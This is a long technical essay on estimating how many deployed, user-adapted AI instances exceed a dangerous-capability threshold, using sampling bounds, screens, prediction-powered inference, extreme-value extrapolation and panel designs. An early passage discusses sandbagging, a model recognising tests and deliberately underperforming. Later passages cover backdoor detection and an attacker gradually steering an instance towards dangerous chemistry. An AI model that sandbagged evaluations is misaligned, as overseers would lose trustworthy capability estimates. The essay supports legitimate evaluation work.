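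Suppose there is a 30% chance that the test method doesn't work on this base model at all, and otherwise it is perfect. Its average sensitivity is 70%, as in the earlier calculation, but 427 clean tests would no longer support a bound of 1%. If 1% of instances were above the threshold, the assessor would still get a clean sample at least 30% of the time, even after testing all 10 million. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because zero true findings divided by any sensitivity is zero.

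A model could cause the same kind of error if it recognises a test and then performs below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI listed awareness of being evaluated as a limitation in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of this awareness. Mowshowitz also notes slightly lower scores on some biology tests and worries about sandbagging, though mainly as a general concern. These findings make it harder to assume that a capability is absent when no sampled instance shows it, although signs of awareness don't show that the model held anything back, and lower scores can have ordinary causes.

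To look for shared misses, the assessor can copy ordinary snapshots, add a skill or adapter known to provide the capability, and check whether the test flags the copies. If it misses most of them, the method is at fault. If it flags them all, the assessor has good evidence that the test detects capabilities as easy to draw out as the added one, but weaker evidence that it detects those that need unusual prompts or many attempts. The assessor could also disguise some tasks as ordinary user requests to see whether instances do worse when a test is obvious.

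Trying several elicitation methods also helps, but counting only the best of several noisy scores creates false alarms. Fortune describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers re-run evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. An assessor looking for dangerous capabilities has a legitimate reason to do something similar, but an instance that truly solves 40% of tasks would score at least 25 out of 50 in one or more of three separate runs about 27% of the time, even if the conditions made no difference. The assessor should choose the strongest method on a separate set of instances, then use it with new tasks on the random sample.

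## Can a cheap screen of every instance show where to spend full tests?

A full test of one instance can take hundreds of task attempts, but a provider can read the size of all 10 million memories from its logs. *Two-phase sampling*, also called double sampling, uses both kinds of measurement, and Neyman published its theory in 1938. The assessor takes a quick measurement of many units, then uses the results to choose a smaller sample for the slower measurement. Here, the quick measurement is a *screen* that flags some instances as more likely to be above the threshold.

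### What could serve as a screen

Memory size is the easiest screen to compute, but it seems to be a weak one. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents played 25 games with a separate memory for each, and memory size mostly reflected how long the game had lasted. The number of deliberate memory lookups per decision was a better guide. It had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of levels completed, although some games may just have suited the agents better.

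Size can also stop growing while use continues. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent working on two business platforms added most of the contents of its skills folder during the first third of the tasks. In *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025), raising the number of procedures an agent could store from 25 to 200 improved its success on simulated household tasks from 68.3% to 87.2%, but raising the limit further lowered success slightly. Size may therefore distinguish new instances from established ones without identifying the most capable. Update counts have a similar weakness, since accuracy rose and then fell with repeated updates in the experiments described earlier.

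A memory's contents can matter much more. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes on what they learned, including a way to make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory, it built an average of two towers instead of six, but its scores on three other goals did not change. This is a reason to have a language model label each memory by topic, if data-protection rules allow it, and flag those about the capability of concern.

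Relevant notes don't guarantee new ability, though. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined 383 episodes in which memory helped an agent with a coding task. In 68% of them, the agent also solved the task in all four runs without memory. The agent succeeded in 71 episodes where all four runs without memory had failed, but memory helped in only six of those.

For tenant adapters, a provider could measure how much each adapter changes the base model's weights. But in *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), training randomly chosen parameters produced similarly large weight changes and almost no change in the model's predictions. More detailed analysis of the weights can work in narrow settings. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict adapters' accuracy on school science questions from their weights alone. Its predictions had a 0.99 correlation with the true scores, but all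 the adapters shared a base model and training task. When the researchers used the model to find adapters trained on mathematics problems, it did worse than simply comparing raw weights.

Probe questions test behaviour directly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model tried to identify adapters with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. It flagged none of 48 such adapters when given a one-page summary of their weights. When given a comparison of outputs, it flagged 41 of them and one of 48 clean adapters. One table in the weight summary covered a part of the network that these adapters leave unchanged, so a better summary might have helped.

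A few probes still give a noisy result. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of tasks, and the screen gives each instance ten tasks and flags those that solve at least five. It would flag 62% of instances that solve 50% of tasks on average, 37% of those that average 40%, and about 3% of those that average 20%.

None of these works measures how well a screen predicts a dangerous capability across real users' instances. Topic labels combined with a few probes look most promising and size alone least promising, but the assessor would have to measure the chosen screen's predictive value during the assessment.

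### Fifty findings among the flagged, none among the rest

Suppose the provider screens all 10 million personal instances and flags 2% of them. The assessor then tests random samples from the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Group | Instances | Full tests | Above the threshold | Estimated contribution to the fleet's share | Contribution at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.20 points | 0.25 points |
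| Unflagged | 9,800,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 points |

The estimate weights each group's result by its share of the fleet:

$$\hat p = W_F\,\frac{x_F}{n_F} + W_U\,\frac{x_U}{n_U} = 0.02\times\frac{50}{500} + 0.98\times\frac{0}{1{,}500} = 0.2\%.$$

This corresponds to 20,000 instances, all of them flagged. But after 1,500 clean tests, the share among unflagged instances could still be as high as 0.2%, or almost 20,000 more. Fay and Feuer's method, which combines weighted counts from several groups, gives an upper bound of 0.39% for the whole fleet.

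A simple random sample of 2,000 from the same fleet would typically contain about four instances above the threshold, and four findings would give an upper bound of 0.46%. The screen therefore improves the bound only modestly, but it finds 50 capable instances to study instead of four. If neither group had produced a finding, the screened design's bound would have been slightly worse, at 0.20% compared with 0.15% for the random sample.

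### Why some unflagged instances need full tests

An assessor could use all 2,000 tests on flagged instances and find about 200 above the threshold. This would give a very precise estimate for that group but no information about the other 98% of the fleet. If 1% of unflagged instances were above the threshold, the true share for the whole fleet would be about 1.2%, six times the 0.2% found through the screen.

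Testing only flagged instances also makes the screen look better than it is. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above some level, so researchers know little about cancer in the others. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

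Testing both flagged and unflagged instances can still give a misleading estimate of the screen's sensitivity if the analysis ignores that the two groups were sampled at different rates. Suppose one of the 1,500 unflagged instances in the sample had been above the threshold. The screen would then have flagged 50 of the 51 capable instances in the sample, an apparent sensitivity of 98%. But the unflagged one represents about 6,500 instances in the fleet, while each flagged one represents 400. Weighting the instances accordingly lowers the estimated sensitivity to 75%.

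The weighted calculation is equivalent to a correction by Begg and Greenes. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, their method uses the proportions found among verified people to estimate how many unverified people have the condition. The estimate can be unstable when the sample contains few cases that the screen missed. In the example, finding one capable instance in the unflagged sample lowers the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 75%. Even if the sample contained none, the true sensitivity could still be as low as about 50%, so an assessor shouldn't conclude from that result that the screen catches every capable instance.

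### How much to spend on the screen

If the screen only uses existing logs, the provider might as well apply it to every instance. Screening with probe questions could be expensive across a whole fleet. If probing one instance costs a thousandth as much as a full test, probing a fleet of 10 million would cost as much as 10,000 full tests.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rating and an expensive one. Let $c_s$ be the cost of a screen, $c_t$ the cost of a full test, $V$ the variance of the full-test results across the fleet, and $u(x)$ the expected squared error of the screen's prediction for an instance with screening result $x$. The best chance of giving that instance a full test is

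$$\pi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_t}\cdot\frac{u(x)}{V-\operatorname{E}[u]}},$$

provided that no chance exceeds 1. Instances with less predictable results should get more full tests, and a more expensive screen should lead the assessor to screen fewer instances and test a larger fraction of them.

Suppose the assessor expects 10% of flagged instances and 0.03% of unflagged ones to be above the threshold. The formula then gives full-testing rates of 68% for flagged instances and 3.9% for unflagged ones. With a budget for 2,000 full tests, the assessor would screen about 37,700 randomly chosen instances and fully test about 510 flagged and 1,450 unflagged ones. The standard error would be 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for a simple random sample on the same budget. Screening the other 9.96 million instances would barely improve the estimate, even if it were free.

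Once the screen has sorted the instances, the formula divides full tests in the same proportions as Neyman allocation, so the split is nearly the same as in the worked case. The formula also shares Neyman allocation's weakness of giving no tests to a group that is assumed to contain no capable instances.

### Correcting predictions with full tests

A screen can give each instance a predicted probability of being above the threshold instead of a flag. *Prediction-powered inference*, which can also correct a grader's errors, averages these predictions over the fleet and uses full tests to remove their average error. If $f_i$ is the prediction for instance $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if a full test finds it above the threshold and 0 otherwise, the estimate from a simple random sample of $n$ full tests is

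$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the predictions average 0.30% across the fleet. Among the tested instances they average 0.32%, but only 0.20% of those instances are above the threshold. The predictions are 0.12 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the fleet is 0.30% minus 0.12 points, or 0.18%. A bad predictor doesn't bias the result, because the second term removes the predictions' average error. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that this formula is the same as an estimator survey statisticians introduced in 1976.

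The classical estimator ignores the predictions and simply takes the share found in the sample. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference uses a weight $\lambda$ to choose between the two:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}} f_i\right).$$

Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 0 gives the classical estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the best weight reduces the number of full tests needed by a proportion of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and results. An $R^2$ of 0.5 therefore cuts the number of tests by about half.

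For a rare capability, even a useful screen can have a low $R^2$. If the screen in the worked case missed no instance with the capability, its $R^2$ would still be only about 0.1, because nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. Prediction-powered inference on a random sample would save only about 10% of the full tests, so the screen would be worth running only if it cost less than about a tenth as much as a full test. Using the same flags to decide which instances to test is much more effective.

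With a poorly chosen weight, the predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the assessor treated each flag in that case as a prediction of 1 and set $\lambda=1$, the variance would be almost nine times that of the classical estimate. The best weight is 0.1, the share of flagged instances that are above the threshold.

The best weight is unknown in practice, and estimating it from the same few tests adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats the classical one only if the correlation between predictions and results exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of tests. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 tests and 0.02 for 2,000. Results for a rare capability are far from normally distributed, and the correlation can't be estimated from a sample in which no test finds the capability.

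Intervals can also be too narrow if the assessor trains the predictor on the same instances used to correct it. In a simulation with 200 labelled cases in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals from a predictor trained this way contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. *Cross-fitting*, which trains the predictor on one part of the data and corrects it on another, raised this to 94.0%. The cross-fitted intervals were still about half as long as the classical ones, while a poorly chosen fixed predictor gave intervals 6% longer than the classical ones.

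To compare groups, the assessor should correct the screen's predictions separately within each group. Suppose the predictions are too high for security researchers and too low for everyone else. A single correction for the whole fleet could leave the overall estimate unbiased but exaggerate the difference between the groups, and Mozer shows that more testing would not remove the bias in that difference. The assessor should also use the same version of the screen for every instance.

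### Choosing the next instance from earlier results

An assessor may learn during testing that most capable instances share a particular skill and want to test more instances that have it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, allow this without biasing the estimate. Their method gives each instance a chance $\pi_i$ of a full test and divides the correction by that chance:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (y_i-f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

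where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the assessor tests instance $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten tested instances each had a predicted probability of 10% and a 1 in 50 chance of selection. If one is above the threshold, it adds $0.9\times50=45$ instances to the estimated total. The other nine each subtract five, so the corrections cancel out, as they should when the prediction is right.

The assessor can update the instances' chances of being tested after every result. Each instance's chance must be fixed before the assessor decides whether to test it, and that same chance must be used to weight its result. Ideally, the chance is proportional to the likely size of the prediction's error. In one of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, this approach needed over 80% fewer labels than the classical method. For slow capability tests, the assessor could update the chances between batches.

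If the predictor is confident but wrong, a single finding can get a very large weight, as it can when selection depends on volume. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the adaptive rule with equal-chance selection, in equal parts by default when they update the predictor during sampling. With 2,000 tests, every personal instance then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tested, so no finding can count as more than 10,000 instances.

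Selecting half the sample uniformly may give too little protection against unreliable uncertainty scores, or more than necessary. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. When a predictor trained on little data produced poor uncertainty scores, adaptive selection gave less precise estimates than uniform selection. They then estimated how reliable the scores were and adjusted the mix of adaptive and uniform selection to match, which gave more precise estimates than either method alone.

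These methods usually calculate intervals from a normal approximation, which is unreliable when there are few or no findings. For a rare capability, it seems safer to reserve a fixed random sample of unflagged instances for the upper bound and use adaptive selection only within the flagged group. In the worked case, the assessor would keep the 1,500 tests of unflagged instances as planned and use early results to choose the other 500.

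## What can be said about extreme instances that were never tested?

A random sample of 2,000 personal instances from a fleet of 10 million will almost certainly miss the most capable one, since each instance has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. But an assessor who records scores can see how quickly instances thin out towards the top of the sample and try to extrapolate to higher scores. *Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation, for example to floods higher than any on record. For adapted instances it gives very wide ranges, and even those could be wrong if the most capable instances developed differently from the rest.

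### Block maxima and exceedances

The older approach divides the data into blocks and keeps only the highest value in each, such as the highest river level of each year. If the maxima of large blocks settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. A fleet has no natural blocks like years, but an assessor could split 2,000 scores into 20 random blocks of 100. Only 20 scores would remain, and the second-highest score in one block would be dropped even if it was higher than every score in another.

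Since the 1970s, statisticians have also modelled *exceedances*, which are all the values above some high level $u$. (They call $u$ the threshold. "Level" avoids confusion with the capability threshold here.) Under mild conditions, the share of exceedances that lie more than $y$ above the level is approximately

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

which becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. This is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. The scale $\sigma$ describes how far exceedances typically reach, and the shape $\xi$ describes how the tail thins out.

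With a level of 60, a scale of 5 and a shape of 0, every further 11.5 points cut the number of instances by a factor of ten. With a shape of 0.2, the first tenfold drop takes about 15 points and the second takes 23, so the tail keeps getting flatter. With a shape of −0.1, the drops take about 10 points and then 8. A negative shape also implies a highest possible score, which *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) gives as $u-\sigma/\xi$, or 110 in this example. If the shape is zero or positive, the curve has no upper limit.

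### Choosing the level and checking the fit

A threshold that is too low lets ordinary scores influence a curve that should describe only extreme ones, while one that is too high leaves few scores to use. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose the threshold and suggests having at least about 20 values above it.

Two common checks use the fact that a generalized Pareto tail keeps its shape when the level rises. In a *parameter stability plot*, the assessor refits the curve at levels such as 60, 62 and 64, and looks for the lowest level above which the shape stays roughly constant. In a *mean excess plot*, the assessor plots the average amount by which scores above each level exceed it, and looks for a straight line. In the example, that average stays at 5 points if the shape is 0. If the shape is 0.2, the average starts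 at 6.25 points and rises by a quarter of a point for every point added to the level. The assessor should also compare the highest scores with those the fitted curve predicts, because a stable shape doesn't prove that the curve fits.

Reading these plots takes a lot of judgement. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) notes that estimates at neighbouring levels depend on each other and become more uncertain as the level rises. Belzile and Davison try many methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Their mean excess plot seems to stabilise towards 50 mm, but an automated version of the same method selects 13.58 mm, the lowest level considered. The estimated shape varies with the level, but the estimate of the heaviest rainfall in 100 years barely changes. This stability is encouraging for rainfall, but the record covers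 139 summers, so estimating a 100-year event requires little extrapolation.

### How many instances score above 90?

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 90. The assessor tests 2,000 personal instances, and 100 of them (5%) score above 60. The fitted scale is 5. The estimated number of instances above 90 in the whole fleet is then

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \left(1+\frac{30\,\xi}{5}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

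| Shape | Highest possible score | Instances above 90 | Instances above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 110 | 52 | fewer than 1 |
| 0 | none | 1,240 | 170 |
| 0.1 | none | 4,500 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | none | 9,700 | 4,200 |

A hundred exceedances are too few to distinguish these shapes. In large samples, the standard error of the shape is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of exceedances. If the estimate is 0, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. That interval is compatible with anywhere from zero to nearly 10,000 instances above 90. Letting the scale vary along with the shape gives much the same range. Belzile and Davison note that the standard error formula may be a poor approximation in small samples.

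Extrapolating from a fitted tail curve does not improve much on simply counting. If none of the 2,000 sampled instances scored above 90, the ordinary upper confidence bound on the number of instances above 90 would be about 15,000, with no assumption about the tail. The corresponding one-sided limit for the curve's shape parameter is about 0.16, which lowers the bound to roughly 7,500 if the fitted curve is right.

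A larger sample helps both methods. With 32,000 tests and 1,600 exceedances, the interval for the shape would shrink to ±0.05, and the estimate would range from about 400 to 2,600 if the scale stayed at 5. But we would then expect about four of the 32,000 tested instances to score above 90. Counting four such instances gives an interval of about 340 to 3,200, which is nearly as narrow.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports this problem with a sample of the same size. Zhou scored a small language model's answers to 2,000 prompts for toxicity and fitted a curve to the 100 highest scores. The estimated shape was 0.69, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.00. When Zhou added random noise to the model's inputs, the estimate rose to 0.97, as if the noise had made extreme answers more common. Both fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference between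 the two estimates shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

Zhou also compared four models at five levels. Two of the models appeared to have different shapes at one level, but no pair did at the other four. An assessor who tried several levels and reported the most convenient one could make the same mistake without noticing, so it is better to fix the rule for choosing the level in advance and also publish the estimates for nearby levels.

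### Forecasts for a single model's outputs

AI researchers have had some success with tail methods when they study one model and vary the prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from each query's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's response shows an unwanted behaviour. It converts this to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which has no upper limit. The researchers then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest score among many more queries.

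The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The researchers also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set value, the closest counterpart to the share above the threshold. Those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A log-normal curve fitted to all the queries was wrong by a factor of thousands, which is good evidence for fitting the tail separately.

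A straight line implies a shape of 0 for the converted scores, and this assumption allows the method to work with ten observations. In the worked case, an assessor who knew that the shape was 0 could narrow the estimate to between about 290 and 3,300 instances. The researchers give theoretical reasons to expect this shape for elicitation probabilities, and their forecasts support it. Nobody has shown that capability scores across users' instances also have this shape.

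Some elicitation probabilities are too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

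To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample $k$ answers from it, and correct for the change:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and the original version is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe one to give each harmful answer, the estimate is 0.02%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, and a language model has to judge which answers are harmful.

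Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a way to further reduce the number of rollouts needed. They blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extrapolate to the original model's compliance rate. In their tests on one small model, this beat importance sampling.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries. They generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, took 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries at random, and predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were close, but the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same question could fall into both. Forecasting for a fleet of 10 million from a sample of 2,000 would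 mean extrapolating to a group 5,000 times as large.

When the forecasting method is applied to a fleet, instances take the place of queries. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* may come more from differences between prompts than from randomness in one model's outputs. That would make the method more relevant here, because the assessor wants to know about differences between instances. Importance sampling is harder to apply to a fleet because it requires the probability of each answer under both versions of the model, and nobody can calculate the probability that ordinary use would produce a particular memory. The assessor can still favour some existing instances when sampling and weight the results to account for their inclusion probabilities, or use importance sampling within one instance to measure a very low success rate.

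Nazeri and colleagues object that neither forecasting study guarantees its estimates. Their own method searches for harmful answers to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds, so the total can't exceed the true probability. Similarly, the number of capable instances found in a fleet is a minimum for the fleet's total, but it doesn't limit how many of the untested instances are capable. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) does provide a guarantee on how many responses a model will give before its first unsafe one, but only if new prompts come from the same distribution as those used for calibration.

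### Ceilings, noise and separate groups

Many capability tests have a maximum score. In the worked case, a shape of 0.2 implies that 4,200 instances score above 100, which is impossible if 100 means solving every task. Zhou found that such a ceiling can badly distort the shape. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 gave shapes of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou converted each score $s$ to $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which has no maximum, the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0.

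Converting the scores changes the estimate. On the original scale, an exponential tail (a shape of 0) gave 1,240 instances scoring above 90. If the assessor converts the scores and continues an exponential tail that is equally steep at 60, the estimate is about 90 instances. Both choices are defensible, and the assessor can't tell from the scores near 60 which is better.

Random test errors push the estimate up. If the true tail is exponential with a scale of 5 points, errors with a standard deviation of 5 points add about 65% to the number of instances measured above any high score. A 50-task test has errors of about that size for an instance that solves 85% of tasks.

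As with variables plans, a more serious problem arises if the top instances form a separate group. Suppose 1,000 people run their instances with tools that write, test and improve skills automatically, and all of these instances score about 95. A random sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 82% of the time. The fitted curve would then describe only the other 9,999,000 instances, and it could pass every check. The mathematical theory would still be correct, because it describes the distribution as the level approaches the very top. But to apply it, the assessor would have to set the level inside the separate group, where the sample has no scores.

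The assessor can test the method by fitting the curve to 200 of the 2,000 scores and forecasting the highest of the other 1,800. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses a similar split between a small fitting set and a large simulated deployment to train agents whose failures are easier to forecast. A failed forecast would be a good reason to abandon the curve, but a successful one would support it only modestly, because the fleet is much larger than the sample and a rare group would probably be missing from both parts.

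### States that a sample never meets

Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why separate groups might form even when the tools are the same. They compare a learning system to a dynamical system with several *attractors*, states it tends to move towards. Each attractor has a *basin*, the set of starting points that lead to it, and histories that start in one basin provide no evidence about the others. For example, an agent's stored notes influence what it retrieves, which may influence what it stores next. A user who rewards the results could reinforce this pattern.

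A single history can reveal a new attractor, but showing that there are no others requires knowing every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues make this argument about simulated histories, where an evaluator may never try the inputs that lead to a dangerous state. A random sample of deployed instances still supports the ordinary bound on the share above the threshold. But extrapolation to untested extremes fails, because scores in one state may not predict scores in another.

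So far this is an analogy. Pacchiardi and colleagues call multiple attractors plausible and treat their frequency as an empirical question. They also suggest how developers could reduce the problem, for example by stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its behaviour is predictable. If a provider enforced such a limit, an assessor would have better reason to believe that the tail is bounded.

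### Instances that someone builds on purpose

A person may also steer an instance towards a dangerous capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker whose chemistry tutoring requests each look harmless but gradually change the system. A random sample would almost certainly miss a single instance of this kind.

Extrapolation can't fill this gap, because the number of such instances depends on what people want and know. There might be none on the day of the snapshot and hundreds one month after someone publishes a working method. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledges that adversaries may adapt.

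The assessor can instead try to build an extreme instance. A skilled team could use the product as a determined customer would, feeding it relevant documents and saving every procedure that works. Like a release test of a fine-tuned model, this can show that the capability is attainable but not how many users have attained it. For a capability that could cause mass casualties, whether anyone can build such an instance matters more than how many people have done so by accident.

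### Testing the most adapted instances directly

Suppose 1,240 instances actually score above 90. A random sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 78% of the time. The assessor could instead test the 1,000 instances with the most stored memory or saved skills, plus 1,000 drawn at random from the rest. If 5% of the 1,240 are in the first group, an accurate test will find all 62 of them. The assessor can then study what those instances have in common, which can't be learned from a fitted curve.

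Using only half the tests on a random sample weakens the bound on the rest of the fleet. If the random half produces no findings, up to about 30,000 of the remaining instances could be above the threshold, compared with 15,000 if a random sample of 2,000 produced none. Heavy adaptation may also have little to do with capability, in which case the first group will probably contain no capable instances. For a severe capability, testing that group still seems a better use of 1,000 tests than making the curve slightly more precise.

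Extrapolation takes almost no extra work once the assessor has the scores from the random half, so it is worth doing as well, as long as the assessor reports the full range and doesn't use the extrapolation to lower the upper confidence bound. Tests of the most adapted instances can also show that a curve fits badly. If a curve with a shape of −0.1 predicted 52 instances above 90 in the whole fleet, and the assessor found 62 in the first thousand, the curve would clearly be wrong.

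## Should the same instances be retested, or new ones drawn each time?

A bound on the share above the threshold describes the fleet on the day of the snapshot. To learn whether that share is rising, the assessor has to test again, perhaps every three months. The assessor can retest the same instances in every round (a *fixed panel*), draw new ones each time (a *fresh sample*), or keep some from the previous round and replace the rest (a *rotating panel*). Fixed panels measure change best, but fresh samples give better averages and more chances to find rare cases. For a rare capability, it seems sensible for at least half of the instances in each round to be new.

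### Why overlap sharpens an estimate of change

Suppose the assessor tests 2,000 personal instances per round and about 1% are above the threshold, so the assessor finds about 20 each time. With fresh samples, the standard error is about 4.4 for each count and about 6.3 for the difference between two counts, which is 0.31 percentage points for the change in the share.

Now suppose the assessor retests the same 2,000 instances, and results in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.8. Of the 20 instances above the threshold in the first round, about 16 will still be above it in the second. About four will have dropped below it, and about four others will have risen above it. The 16 cancel out of the comparison, so only the eight that crossed the threshold contribute to the error, and the standard error falls to 0.14 points. Fresh samples would need 10,000 tests per round to match that.

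In general, if each round's estimate has variance $V$, a fraction $m$ of the sample overlaps, and the correlation between rounds is $\rho$, the variance of the change is

$$2V(1-m\rho).$$

The gain from retesting the same instances depends on the correlation between rounds, which could be much lower than 0.8. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, considers 0.8 realistic for whether a person has a job, but suggests about 0.5 for whether a person is unemployed. Test errors lower the correlation further. If the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and its errors are independent between rounds, a true correlation of 0.8 would become a correlation of 0.18 between the flags. After correction for those errors, the standard error of the change would be 0.60 points with a fixed panel and 0.67 with fresh samples. Retesting the same instances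 therefore helps little unless the full test is accurate.

### Why fresh samples give a better average

The correlation is a disadvantage when estimating an average over several rounds. A panel that happens to contain too many capable instances in the first round will probably contain too many in the next three, whereas errors in fresh samples tend to cancel out. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for rounds of 2,000 tests. In the half-replaced designs, each instance stays for two rounds.

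| Design | Current share | Change since last round | Average of four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample each round | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Half replaced, simple averages | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Half replaced, composite estimates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Fixed panel | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

(A composite estimate also uses results from the previous round, as explained below.)

Rare capabilities strengthen the case for fresh samples. If 0.05% of the fleet were permanently above the threshold, a panel of 2,000 would have a 37% chance of including none of those instances, and would then miss them in every round. The chance that four fresh samples of the same size would all miss them is only 2%.

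*Repeated sample surveys for monitoring population parameters*, a textbook chapter on spatial sampling, ranks the designs the same way for estimating change and averages. It also describes a *supplemented panel*, which combines a permanent group with a fresh sample each round. For estimating a trend over many rounds, it reports that a fixed panel did best when the correlation was strong but relatively poorly when it was weak. The safe choice was to alternate between two samples, revisiting the first in odd rounds and the second in even ones.

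### How the US measures unemployment

The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, has used a rotating panel since 1953. Under its 4-8-4 pattern, a household answers questions for four months, leaves for eight, and returns for four more. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (2019), three quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier.

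The Bureau then combines old and new information in a *composite estimator*:

$$\hat Y'_t = (1-K)\,\hat Y_t + K\,(\hat Y'_{t-1}+\hat\Delta_t) + A\,\hat\beta_t.$$

Here $\hat Y_t$ is the estimate from this month's sample alone, $\hat Y'_{t-1}$ is last month's composite estimate, and $\hat\Delta_t$ is the change among households present in both months. The last term adjusts for differences between incoming and continuing households. For unemployment, $K$ is 0.4 and $A$ is 0.3.

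Suppose an assessor's previous composite estimate was 1.0%, the share among retested instances rose by 0.2 points, and the new round alone gives 1.3%. With $K=0.4$ and the last term left out, the composite estimate is $0.6\times1.3+0.4\times(1.0+0.2)$, or 1.26%. Because the share rose by only 0.2 points among the retested instances, part of the apparent rise from 1.0% to 1.3% was probably luck in the new draw.

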